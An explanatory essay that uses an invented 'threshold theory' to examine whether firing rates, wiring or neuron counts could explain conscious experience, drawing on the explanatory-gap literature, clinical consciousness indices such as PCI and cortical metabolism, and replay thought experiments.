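# Brute Emergence and Consciousness: Could a Particular Wiring, Firing Rate or Number of Units Explain Experience?

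## What does it mean to say that a theory of consciousness explains nothing?

A system has *experience*, or phenomenal consciousness, if being that system feels like something from its own perspective (Chalmers, 2002, *Varieties of Emergence*). Feeling pain and seeing red are examples. People have experience and bricks presumably do not, and researchers who build theories of consciousness want to know what makes the difference. *A theory of consciousness* describes the usual approach, in which a theorist picks out a neural, cognitive or informational process and proposes that experience accompanies it. Critics reply that such a proposal reports a correlation and explains nothing. If nothing further links the process to experience, then experience is a case of *brute emergence*, meaning that it appears in certain systems although nothing in the nature of their parts accounts for it.

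An invented example, the threshold theory, makes the dispute easier to follow. Under this theory, a system has experience if and only if at least one million recurrently connected units fire at 40 hertz (40 times a second) or more. Units are recurrently connected when they send signals back to one another in loops. These conditions are functional parameters, meaning measurable features of how a system is organised or runs, like a car engine's number of cylinders or its revolutions per minute. At 39 hertz, or with 999,999 units, the system has no experience at all.

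Suppose that every system anyone ever examined fitted the threshold theory perfectly. The critics would still object, and their argument runs like this:

1. The threshold theory amounts to the claim that experience occurs in exactly those systems whose wiring, firing rate and number of units meet the stated values.
2. To explain why a system has experience, a theory must show why the conditions it names bring experience, when they might have brought none.
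3. A perfect match between the conditions and experience does not show this, and neither does anything in the description of the units, their connections and their firing.
4. Therefore the threshold theory, even if it is true, does not explain why any system has experience.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true by stipulation. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue either that premise 2 sets too high a standard for explanation, or that premise 3 is wrong and a better understanding of the firing and wiring would show why there is experience.

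Scientists in the field recognise the demand. Francis Crick, who helped to start the search for neural correlates of consciousness (the brain activity that goes with a given experience), chose the word "correlate" because it is neutral about what connects the two. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* accepts this as a first step and then asks why the correlation exists. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* points out that correlations are easy to find, since any two variables correlate to some degree in some sample. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (2026) treats something close to premise 2 as a constraint on every viable theory, but concedes that direct tests of it are hard to find. The threshold theory is a useful test case because its correlation is perfect, so any fault in the theory must lie somewhere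 other than the data.

### Three complaints

People who find the threshold theory unsatisfying may be asking why firing of any sort should give rise to experience at all (the *missing link*), why the threshold should be 40 hertz and not 38 or 400 (the *arbitrary value*), or how losing one unit or one hertz could end experience altogether (the *sudden switch*). Chalmers (1995) raises the last two questions together in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, in an argument about replacing neurons one at a time.

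A theorist can resolve one of these and leave the others unresolved. Suppose physiologists derived the number 40 by showing that signals take so long to travel round a loop that no loop can hold a pattern steady at a slower rate. The value would no longer be arbitrary. But they would have derived a fact about loops and patterns, and it would still be fair to ask why holding a pattern steady should feel like anything.

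A theorist might instead replace the threshold with a slope, so that experience grows fainter as the firing slows, with no cut-off. This removes the sudden switch but still doesn't explain why firing is linked to experience. It also keeps an arbitrary value, because the theory gives no reason for the slope's steepness.

A precise number and an abrupt change are not suspicious in themselves. Water freezes abruptly at a definite temperature, and this isn't puzzling because the behaviour of its molecules explains it. The number and the abrupt change look more suspicious in the threshold theory because it has no comparable explanation for them.

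### Brute facts, supervenience and emergence

A *brute fact* is a fact that has no further explanation. The basic strength of gravity may be one, since physicists measure it but do not derive it. The fact that a tossed coin landed heads is not brute, because it has an explanation even if nobody bothers to work it out. *Brute Facts about Emergence* (2018) reports a narrower usage, on which only contingent truths (truths that could have been false) can be brute. Many philosophers hold that if pain is identical to some brain state, it is necessarily identical to it. If that identity had no explanation, it would be brute in the wider sense but not in the narrower one.

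Anyone who accepts the threshold theory as more than a coincidence also accepts a claim of *supervenience*. Properties of type A supervene on properties of type B when no two things can differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger whose copy of an El Greco matches the original in every microphysical detail. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical details. Price does not supervene on them, because the two paintings differ in price. If the threshold theory holds, two systems can differ in whether they have experience only if they differ in wiring, firing rate or number of units.

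A supervenience claim states a pattern of variation but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, does not give the reason for it. Philosophers normally expect a reason. Few supervenience claims are plausibly brute, and appealing to one that nobody can explain tends to look like mystery-mongering.

An emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. *Emergence* gives a general definition in which such a property arises once a system reaches a certain level of complexity, so the definition already includes something like a threshold. But the word "emergence" covers quite different cases.

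*Weak emergence* is the unproblematic kind, in which someone could in principle deduce the property of the whole from the parts and their arrangement. Liquidity is the standard example. No single water molecule is liquid, but the molecules slide past one another without locking into a lattice, and Strawson observes in *Realistic Monism* that this sliding simply is the liquidity. Chalmers defines weak emergence slightly differently, by whether the result is unexpected, but his example satisfies both definitions. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, surprising patterns travel across the grid, and anyone with enough patience could deduce them from the rules and the starting position.

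In *strong emergence*, a property depends on the parts, but nobody could deduce it from them, even in principle. A toothache would be an example if those who believe in strong emergence are right, because all the facts about the nerve would determine the ache, but nobody could deduce the ache from those facts alone. The idea goes back to the British emergentists of the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that the parts completely determine the emergent property, but that nobody could deduce it from even the most complete knowledge of those parts in isolation or in other wholes. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case in nature.

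*Brute emergence* adds the condition that nothing in the nature of the parts accounts for the new property. An example would be a bag of marbles that hums a tune whenever it holds a hundred marbles or more, even though nothing about marbles, bags or air explains the hum. Strawson thinks brute emergence is impossible. The critics charge that the threshold theory makes experience something like the hum.

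### The explanatory gap

The missing link is a version of what Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, called the explanatory gap. Levine, a philosopher, compared two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals.)

Each is an identity claim. On Saul Kripke's theory of reference, each is true in every possible world if it is true at all. Yet each seems as if it might have been false.

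The appearance goes away on reflection in the case of heat. Someone who tries to imagine heat without moving molecules is imagining something else that feels warm on the skin and pushes mercury up a thermometer. Before anyone discovered what heat is, the concept of heat was just the concept of whatever has those effects. Chemistry and physics explain how moving molecules could have those effects, and after that there is nothing more about heat to understand.

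The discovery of C-fibres explains what pain does. Pain warns of damage and makes an animal pull back. A sharp point excites certain nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off the withdrawal. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and Levine found nothing in C-fibre firing that makes it fit that feeling better than another. Nor can we say, as we could with heat, that a person who imagines pain without C-fibres is imagining something that merely seems like pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain.

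Kripke had used the same intuition to argue that such identities are false. Levine took it to support a weaker claim, about what we can understand and know, and did not conclude that materialism is false. He also argued that functionalists face the same gap. They hold that the right functional organisation is enough for experience, whatever the parts are made of. But if we replace the statement about C-fibres with "to be in pain is to be in functional state F", we can still ask why F should feel like that. The threshold theory therefore doesn't avoid the gap by allowing its units to be neurons or anything else.

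Most of Levine's examples concern which feeling goes with which state, such as why this firing hurts or why processing red light does not produce the look of green. Polger and Sufka show that the puzzle can arise for every brain process and every sensation, until it is hard to see how any brain process could go with any sensation. The threshold theory faces the puzzle only in this general form, because it concerns just whether there is experience, not pains or colours in particular.

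Levine imagined aliens who behave as we do when in pain, but whose hydraulic nervous systems open "D-valves" where ours fire C-fibres. Whether they feel what we feel depends on whether pain is C-fibre firing or the broader state of firing C-fibres *or* opening D-valves, and he could see no possible evidence that would decide between them. If we understood why C-fibre firing hurts, the properties that explained it would also settle how similar to us a creature must be to feel pain. The same applies to the 40 hertz figure. The right value should follow from an explanation of why brain activity produces experience, but deriving the value by some other route, as the physiologists did above, does not supply that explanation.

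The thought is much older than Levine. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz asked his reader to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts that act on one another but nothing to explain a perception. Likewise, a visitor to an enlarged threshold machine could count the million units, trace the loops and time the firing, and so confirm that the machine meets the theory's conditions, without finding any reason why it should feel like something to be the machine.

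Leibniz himself used "perception" broadly, for any state that represents many things within a unity, including states the perceiver is not aware of. He concluded that perception belongs to simple substances and never to machines. Scholars dispute how his mill argument works. Duncan notes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that some read it as an argument from inexplicability and others as an argument from the unity of the subject. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth. The argument is a direct precursor of the explanatory gap only if it is read as an argument from inexplicability.

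### The strength and the shape of a psychophysical law

A *psychophysical law* is a law of nature linking physical or functional conditions to experience. In the 1995 paper, Chalmers separates two questions about such laws. The question of *shape* is which physical properties the law links to experience: biochemical properties, quantum-mechanical properties, or the system's functional organisation. The question of *strength* is whether the link is necessary, so that experience is nothing over and above the physical process, or contingent, like the law of gravity.

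The threshold theory specifies wiring, firing rate and number of units, but not what the units are made of. This makes it close to functionalism, though not quite a version of it. Chalmers defines a functional organisation by the number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. This definition doesn't include speed, so two systems could share an organisation while one ran at half the speed of the other. The threshold theory might then imply that only the faster one has experience.

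The theory leaves open whether the link between physical properties and experience is metaphysically necessary or contingent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an image from Kripke. Once God has fixed the physical properties, she has nothing more to do if the link is necessary, but must add another law if it is contingent. Levine found the contingent view in John Locke, who thought that God chose which sensations to attach to the motions of particles and could have chosen differently. Chalmers also takes the link to be contingent, so that a world physically identical to ours could lack experience. He concludes that nature contains fundamental psychophysical laws in addition to those of physics.

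One can accept the threshold theory on either picture. Both imply that the same systems in the actual world are conscious, so we could not tell them apart by counting units or measuring firing rates. Someone could therefore get the form of the law exactly right and still not know why there is experience.

### What would count as an explanation

How much the critics are asking for depends on what an explanation is, and at least four things commonly go by that name.

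The least demanding kind of explanation is *subsumption under a law*. On the deductive-nomological model, which Levine cites from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the situation. The threshold theory does well by this standard. If all systems that meet its conditions have experience, and this brain meets them, then this brain has experience. The theory could even explain why a patient lost consciousness when her neurons slowed to 38 hertz, so "explains nothing" is too strong if it includes particular cases like hers. But the critics want an explanation of the general law, which the deduction takes as a premise. Levine rejected the deductive model as insufficient for this purpose and asked for an account that makes the phenomenon intelligible, though he admitted that he had no theory of intelligibility.

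A *mechanism* is a chain of parts and processes that shows how something does what it does. Physicists supply one for heat, and physiologists supply one for pain's effects. A mechanism for the threshold theory might show how 40-hertz firing leads to memory, attention and speech. To answer the critics, it would also have to explain the feeling, but Levine argues that a mechanism only ever explains what a state does.

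An *identity* would make the perfect match between experience and recurrent firing above the threshold unsurprising, because they would be the same thing. Water is H₂O, for example, so no sample can be one without being the other. Some philosophers add that an identity needs no explanation of its own. Others are unpersuaded, and *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) presents their objection as a current one, reporting that many have argued that any account built up from physics leaves a "brute identity" between experience and its physical basis.

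The most demanding standard of explanation is *deduction* from the physical facts alone, with no psychophysical law among the premises. The travelling patterns in a cellular automaton meet this standard. Chalmers argues that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. He includes the facts about consciousness because he thinks the being could not deduce them from the physical facts. For example, he thinks a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not work out what it is like to see red.

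## Which measurable quantities have been tied to consciousness, and how well?

The threshold theory fits every case only because it is stipulated to, and real candidates fit less well. Researchers have tied consciousness to a firing rhythm of about 40 hertz, to the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, and to the rate at which the cortex burns glucose. Each of these tracks consciousness in some people under some conditions. The threshold theory also claims that its conditions are both *necessary* (there is no experience without them) and *sufficient* (there is always experience with them). A measurement can be evidence against one of these claims but not the other.

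### Firing at about 40 hertz

In 1990 Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed that visual awareness depends on neurons in the cortex firing in step at roughly 40 hertz. They wanted to solve the binding problem, which is how a person watching a red ball roll past sees one thing when separate groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement. They suggested that neurons responding to the same object fire in step, which marks their signals as belonging together.

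A population of neurons can oscillate at 40 hertz even when each cell fires on only some of the cycles, but the threshold theory requires each of its million units to fire 40 times a second.

The hypothesis has not survived in its simple form. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, report gamma activity (about 35 to 80 hertz) without consciousness, for example during anaesthesia. This is evidence against Koch's own earlier proposal. *Illuminating consciousness* also reports gamma activity in dreamless sleep, and concludes that gamma oscillations cannot be a neural correlate of consciousness, although they do accompany attention.

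These findings count against the idea that a gamma rhythm is sufficient for consciousness. An anaesthetised patient still has far more than a million neurons connected in loops, and if those neurons keep up a gamma rhythm while the patient experiences nothing, the rhythm is not enough. Fast activity could still be necessary, and two results give some sign that it matters, though neither is specific to 40 hertz. *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (Storm, Klink and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from electrodes inside human brains, in which sensory stimulation produced a faint but prolonged gamma response. Storm and colleagues think it probably corresponds to late EEG signals (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) that accompany conscious perception. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that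 in patients who are awake but show no sign of awareness, activity above 20 hertz drops away after a magnetic pulse, much as it does in sleep.

Other researchers have asked which neurons fire when a person or animal sees something. Storm and colleagues recommend holding the stimulus constant while the experience changes, so that any change in firing cannot be due to the stimulus. Binocular rivalry makes this possible. When one eye is shown a face and the other a sunburst pattern, the viewer sees them alternately, each for a second or so. In the 1990s David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to signal which of the two they saw, and recorded from cells that respond to faces. About nine in ten of these cells fired only while the monkey was signalling a face. But the method is correlational, as Storm and colleagues caution. The cells might produce the experience or belong to a stage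 just before or after it.

### The number of neurons

The number of neurons in a brain region is a poor measure of its importance to consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and has far more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Tononi and Koch put its share at 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion. People who lose part or nearly all of it to a stroke or injury slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they do not complain that their consciousness has dimmed. Yet damage to the much smaller brainstem typically causes immediate coma, as *Illuminating consciousness* points out.

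The evidence comes from clinical cases, but the contrast is so large that a controlled experiment would add little. Patients can lose tens of billions of neurons in the cerebellum and still have experiences. These cases don't show whether a cerebellum has some experience of its own, since it has no way to report one. The threshold theory is consistent with them because it counts only recurrently connected units, and the cerebellum is wired differently from the cortex. Integrated information theory (IIT) offers an explanation of that difference.

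The threshold theory implies that bees feel nothing, because they have about 800,000 neurons and the theory requires one million. Tononi and Koch regard the experience of such animals as an open question, and note that the bee's feedback circuits are up to ten times as dense as those of the mammalian cortex. They raise a similar question about patients in whom only a few islands of cortex still work amid widespread damage, asking how big an island must be before it feels like anything. No one has a measurement that would answer this, so the figure of one million could not have come from measurement.

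### The complexity of the brain's response

The best-supported threshold in the field concerns the way the cortex reacts when an experimenter disturbs it. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to help assess brain-injured patients who do not respond. The patient need not hear, understand or move. Calculating the index takes five steps:

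1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in a small area of cortex fire. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The experimenter repeats it about 150 times, roughly two seconds apart.
2. Some 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. Averaging across pulses removes activity unrelated to the stimulation.
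3. Software estimates which parts of the cortex were active at each moment. A statistical test converts the estimate into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment. A one means that the pulse had a significant effect there and then.
4. A compression algorithm, related to those that make ZIP files, counts the distinct patterns in the table.
5. A final calculation corrects the count for the size of the table and its proportion of ones.

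In symbols, PCI = *c* log₂*L* / (*LH*), where *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H* is the source entropy. If *p* is the proportion of ones, *H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). *H* equals 1 when half the entries are ones and about 0.47 when a tenth are. A table with few ones has less room for variety, and dividing by *H* adjusts for this. If the table has hardly any ones, researchers set the index to zero.

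The index is low when the response stays near the coil or spreads as a slow wave that looks much the same everywhere. It is high when many regions respond to the pulse in different ways. *Integrated information theory* (2026) reports that the index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in quiet wakefulness.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) looked for a cutoff on the index that would separate conscious from unconscious conditions. They began with 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured but able to communicate, who could all say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people do not respond but later describe experiences. The unconscious conditions included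 dreamless sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two sets of conditions without error, partly because the researchers chose the cutoff that best separated these same people.

The more important test was on 81 patients who could not communicate. Of these, 38 were in a *minimally conscious state*, meaning they showed inconsistent but purposeful behaviour, such as sometimes following a command. The other 43 were in a *vegetative state*, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They opened their eyes and had cycles of sleep and waking, but showed only reflexes. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff (*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 2020). The two researchers who calculated the index there did not know the diagnoses.

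| Patients | Casarotto and colleagues | Sinitsyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious, PCI above 0.31 | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Vegetative, PCI above 0.31 | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |
| Vegetative, PCI low but above zero | 21 of 43 | 7 of 11 |
| Vegetative, PCI zero | 13 of 43 | 0 of 11 |

The index picked out nearly all the minimally conscious patients in both studies. The vegetative patients with high values might have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index might have been wrong about them. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four such patients. One had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved. Three patients are too few to settle which explanation is right, and a conscious patient might never regain the ability to show it.

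The index has held up well since then. Ziemann and colleagues, a large group of specialists in the technique, still give 0.31 as the cutoff and estimate that about 20% of vegetative patients may have covert consciousness. They also note that the equipment and analysis require expertise, and that a patient who grows drowsy can score too low. Most of the evidence comes from patients weeks or years after their injury, but researchers have begun to use the method in intensive care. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes its use on one critically ill patient who appeared vegetative. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, a study of 120 patients, began in November 2024.

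The figure of 0.31 depends on the electrodes, the statistics and the compression method. Researchers have devised a variant that works with simpler equipment and computes complexity differently. Its values also reflect more than whether a person is conscious. Ziemann and colleagues describe a study of 33 stroke patients in which the 14 who developed delirium had lower values than the others. Delirious patients are confused and inattentive, but most people would hesitate to say that such patients feel nothing.

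There is even less reason to apply the cutoff to systems other than human brains. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, calculated a similar index for small artificial agents that their builder does not consider conscious. Some agents had a shared workspace that connected their parts more closely. If complexity tracked integration in every system, these agents should have scored higher, but they scored lower. Phua concludes that the measure does not carry over straightforwardly from brains to engineered systems. The cutoff of 0.31 is a diagnostic boundary for human patients, and it does not explain why a complex response to a magnetic pulse should accompany experience in them or in anything else.

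IIT inspired the index, and *Integrated information theory* calls the index's results encouraging but distinguishes two versions of the theory. The strong version identifies experience with certain quantities in every system. The weak version holds only that such quantities go with consciousness in particular experimental settings. The patient studies fit the weak version but do not establish the strong one.

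### The energy the cortex uses

Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, looked for the minimum brain metabolism needed for awareness. They used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure glucose uptake in the cortex of 131 brain-injured patients and 28 healthy volunteers. Severe injuries interfere with the usual ways of calibrating these scans, so the researchers compared uptake in the cortex with uptake in head tissue outside the brain. They averaged uptake across the better-preserved hemisphere, because people can remain aware with only one.

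Cortical metabolism averaged 38% of normal in vegetative patients, 56% in minimally conscious patients, and 63% in patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state. Stender and colleagues set a cutoff using 35 patients and tested it on the rest. The best cutoff was 41% of normal in the first group and 42% in the second. The cutoff correctly classified 88% of the vegetative and minimally conscious patients. All healthy volunteers and all patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state were above it.

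Eleven vegetative patients were wrongly placed above the line, and a year later eight of them had recovered consciousness and the other three had died. Three minimally conscious patients were wrongly placed below it. The paper's higher figure, 94%, counts a patient as correctly placed if their metabolism matched either their state at the time or an imminent recovery.

Eight of the eleven patients recovered, which is impressive but has two possible explanations. They may already have been conscious when scanned, or their brains may have had enough energy to become conscious later. Stender and colleagues describe adequate metabolism as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for regaining awareness. But it may not be necessary. Three minimally conscious patients fell below the supposed minimum, and if their bedside diagnoses and scans were right, they were aware without that much energy.

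Stender and colleagues also call the 42% boundary "sharply defined", which describes how well a single number divides a group of patients. They scanned patients at a single point in time and did not follow anyone's metabolism across the boundary, so their data cannot show whether awareness switches on suddenly when a patient crosses it.

In a press release carried by Technology Networks, the researchers called for a check in an independent patient population. A different method provides some support: Ziemann and colleagues report that PCI values are related to how much metabolism remains after an injury. But the metabolic threshold is even further from explaining experience than PCI is. The liver burns glucose too, so energy use presumably matters only because of what neurons do with the energy. A low reading may just mean that something else has silenced the neurons.

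### Ignition

The patient studies concern whether someone is conscious at all. Other experiments test whether an awake person consciously sees or hears a particular thing. Some researchers describe a sudden change in brain activity when this happens, which they call *ignition*. Ignition is part of global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network spanning much of the cortex broadcasts it to many specialised processors.

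Experimenters often study the change with *masking*. A word or shape appears briefly on a screen, followed by a second pattern, the mask. People report only the mask if the gap is very short, but they report the first item as well if the gap is slightly longer. Workspace theorists hold that a stimulus below the threshold excites the sensory areas and then fades, while one just above it sets off widespread activity that sustains itself.

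Their preferred sign of ignition is an EEG wave called the P3b, which appears when, for instance, a sequence of sounds breaks an expected pattern. Storm and colleagues report that the wave occurs only in people who are aware of the stimulus. But it is often missing in people who are plainly conscious, including healthy subjects, so it cannot be necessary for experience. Its reliability as a positive sign is also in some doubt, because *Illuminating consciousness* reports false positives, some in coma patients, for the P300, the broader family of waves that includes the P3b.

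The abruptness may also come partly from how experimenters collect reports. Tononi and Koch observe that experimenters often give subjects just two buttons, "seen" and "not seen". These cannot record a faint or partial experience, so the answers will jump from one to the other even if the experience grows gradually.

It is also unclear what ignition measures. Philosophers distinguish experience itself from *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Storm and colleagues note that workspace theorists have mainly studied access and typically deny that anything further needs explaining. Someone who accepts the distinction can agree that access begins abruptly and still think that experience begins gradually. A sudden change in access is also easy to produce in a simple system. Phua built agents with a workspace of four memory slots.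 Removing some slots had comparatively little effect on the spread of information, but removing all four made it collapse.

### Losing and regaining responsiveness under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia looks more like the threshold theory's sudden switch, because it seems to remove experience as a whole. A patient may answer a question, receive a little more of the drug, and fail to answer the next one. But the switch does not happen at one fixed dose. In experiments, mice and fruit flies stopped responding at one concentration and did not respond again until the concentration had fallen well below it. Researchers call this resistance to changing state *neural inertia*. Results in people are more mixed.

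Inertia means that an animal can be in two different states at the same drug concentration, depending on whether it is going under or coming round, so no threshold based on dose alone could be correct. A threshold in firing or wiring still might be, because the animal's neurons could behave differently when it is going under than when it is coming round, even at the same concentration.

These doses mark the loss and return of responsiveness, which is not the same as experience. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a trial of sedation in healthy volunteers, uses the time volunteers take to respond again as its main outcome and treats their capacity for consciousness while unresponsive as a separate question. The distinction matters because people under ketamine stop responding but may later describe vivid experiences. In the benchmark tests, their complexity index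 stayed above the cutoff of 0.31. People under propofol also stopped responding, but they reported no experiences afterwards and their index was below the cutoff.

So experience need not end when a patient stops answering. The complexity index cannot show whether experience ends abruptly, because one measurement takes several minutes and, as Ziemann and colleagues explain, averages over any changes within that time.

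### The reliance on report and behaviour

To find these cutoffs, investigators first needed another way to tell who was conscious, and they always relied on what people or animals said or did. Volunteers described their experiences or denied having any, neurologists scored patients' reactions at the bedside, and monkeys gave a trained signal. Ziemann and colleagues accept that we can only infer whether someone else is conscious, and that behaviour remains the clinical gold standard.

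Reports can mislead in either direction. A sleepwalker may talk while experiencing little or nothing. A person who wakes with nothing to report may have had no experience or may have forgotten one. Forgetting is a particular concern with midazolam, which is known to prevent people from forming memories, yet the benchmark counted people under midazolam anaesthesia as unconscious.

Brain scans can sometimes provide evidence of consciousness in patients who do not respond physically. Ziemann and colleagues describe a patient who appeared vegetative but produced the expected brain activity when asked to imagine performing certain tasks. This is strong evidence of consciousness because the patient was following instructions, which is a form of behaviour even when it is seen only in a scanner. The test works only for patients who can hear and understand the request and keep their attention on it.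 The complexity index does not have these requirements, but when it indicates consciousness and every form of behaviour indicates the opposite, there is no third test to settle which is right.

The difficulty is greater outside our own species. Casarotto and colleagues could set a cutoff for people by starting with 150 subjects who could describe their own states. There is no such group for bees, or for machines made of a million units.

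## Is it the firing, the wiring or the number of units that matters?

Studies of patients cannot show which functional parameter matters, because the parameters change together in a living brain. A drug that slows neurons also alters which neurons influence which, and an injury that destroys neurons also destroys their connections. Philosophers and neuroscientists have therefore devised thought experiments and small computer models in which one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. These show what a theory's supporters must accept about cases its creators never considered, although they cannot detect experience any better than a scanner can.

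### Firing without wiring

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, keep every neuron's firing the same and take away the neurons' influence on one another. Their thought experiment updates a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every action potential (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron produces when it fires) in every neuron of her brain. Three steps follow:

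1. *Replay.* An electrode in each neuron makes it fire again at exactly the recorded times. The electrode overrides every other influence on the neuron's voltage, so no neuron affects when another one fires. The woman presses the button again, because the neurons that control her finger fire as they did before.
2. *Disconnection.* The experimenters block every synapse in the brain, a synapse being the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. The firing stays the same, because the electrodes already controlled all of it.
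3. *Scattering.* Surgeons remove the visual cortex and keep it alive while the replay continues in both parts. They could go on cutting until every neuron sat in a dish of its own, far from the others and still firing on schedule.

Nobody could do this today. Researchers routinely control single cells in this way, but the largest electrode array Gidon and colleagues cited had 65,536 channels, far too few for a whole brain.

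At each step we have to decide whether the woman still sees green. Anyone who thinks experience depends on firing alone must say yes every time, since the firing never changes, and so must accept that neurons in separate dishes jointly see green. If we say no at step 2, then something about synapses matters besides the firing they cause. If we say no only at step 3, then either a scalpel cut matters even though blocking a synapse did not, or the distance between neurons matters.

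Someone who thinks that experience depends on causal organisation, meaning which neurons affect which, can say no at step 1. That answer also has a drawback, because it implies that she sees green during the recording but nothing during the replay, even though the same neurons fire at the same times in the same skull. It also implies that her report is false when she presses the button the second time.

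Gidon and colleagues then ask at which step each of the main theories implies that experience ends. Integrated information theory implies that it ends at step 1. If experience is the brain's electromagnetic field, it can last until step 3, when the surgery changes the field's shape. Crick and Koch's theory gives no reason for it to end at any step. Global workspace theorists might doubt that experience continues at step 2 or 3, but a replay could reproduce the whole pattern of ignition, and nothing in the theory rules out a scattered workspace.

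Gidon and colleagues put recurrent processing theory in the same group. Its author, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that we see something consciously when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. If this feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, the electrodes can replace it. But a supporter of the theory could say that experience depends on the feedback itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out a similar reading, in which experience requires parts that physically constrain one another.

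The threshold theory has the same ambiguity, because it requires "recurrently connected" units. If that means an anatomical connection, the woman still meets the condition at steps 1 and 2. If it means that signals pass between the units, she fails at step 2. If it means that the units affect one another's firing, she fails at step 1. Measurements on an ordinary brain would not have revealed the ambiguity, because all three occur together there.

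Gidon and colleagues offer a comparison that seems to favour firing. If we replayed the recorded activity of every cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood even though no cell was triggering the next, which suggests that replaying a brain's firing would likewise produce experience. The comparison supports this only if firing produces experience the way contraction moves blood. Experience could instead depend on cells affecting one another, as a conversation depends on speakers answering each other. Two loudspeakers playing the two halves of a recorded telephone call produce every word on time, but they aren't having a conversation because neither is answering the other.

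Electrodes in the visual cortex already give some blind patients flashes of vision, which suggests a partial test. If mutual influence between neurons is necessary for experience, then as a device controls more of the cortex, the patient should at some point begin to see less instead of more. She could report this if the device did not control the rest of her brain. This test would not work for the full replay, because her report would be part of the recording.

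### Things that would have happened

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a replay in which the electrodes do nothing. This version addresses the worry that the electrodes disrupt something in the original replay, where they are very active.

The researchers simulated a "visual cortex" of five neurons in a ring, fed by two input nodes. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others. Green light activates both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one node, and a single neuron fires. The researchers recorded the neurons' voltages under green light, then replayed them through a device that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only when the two differ.

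When Gidon and colleagues showed the network a red light during the replay, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it a green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the device injected no current and the neurons drove one another just as they would have with the device switched off. But the network could no longer respond differently to different colours, because the device would have corrected any departure from the recording. They call the device a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only what would have happened under other inputs.

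The five-neuron network stands in for whatever computation a reader thinks is enough for experience, so the argument does not depend on five neurons seeing green. Its target is *computational functionalism*, the view that some computation is enough. A computation is usually taken to include what the system would do with other inputs. A calculator that always displays 4 is not adding, even when someone types 2 + 2. So with the device on, the network no longer performs the original computation, and a computational functionalist seems forced to say that its experience has changed or gone, even though the device has done nothing to the network.

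The philosopher Tim Maudlin had reached a similar result in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) by adding idle machinery. He supposed that running some program is enough for experience, and imagined a simple machine that passes by rote through the states the program would go through on one particular input. This machine is not running the program, because it would go wrong on any other input. With spare machinery attached to take over if the input were different, it would respond correctly to every input, so by the usual standard it would be running the program. But on the actual input, the spare machinery never moves. Maudlin thought it absurd that connecting or disconnecting parts that do nothing could make experience come and go. He concluded that if experience depends on a system's physical activity at the time, running a program cannot be enough for it.

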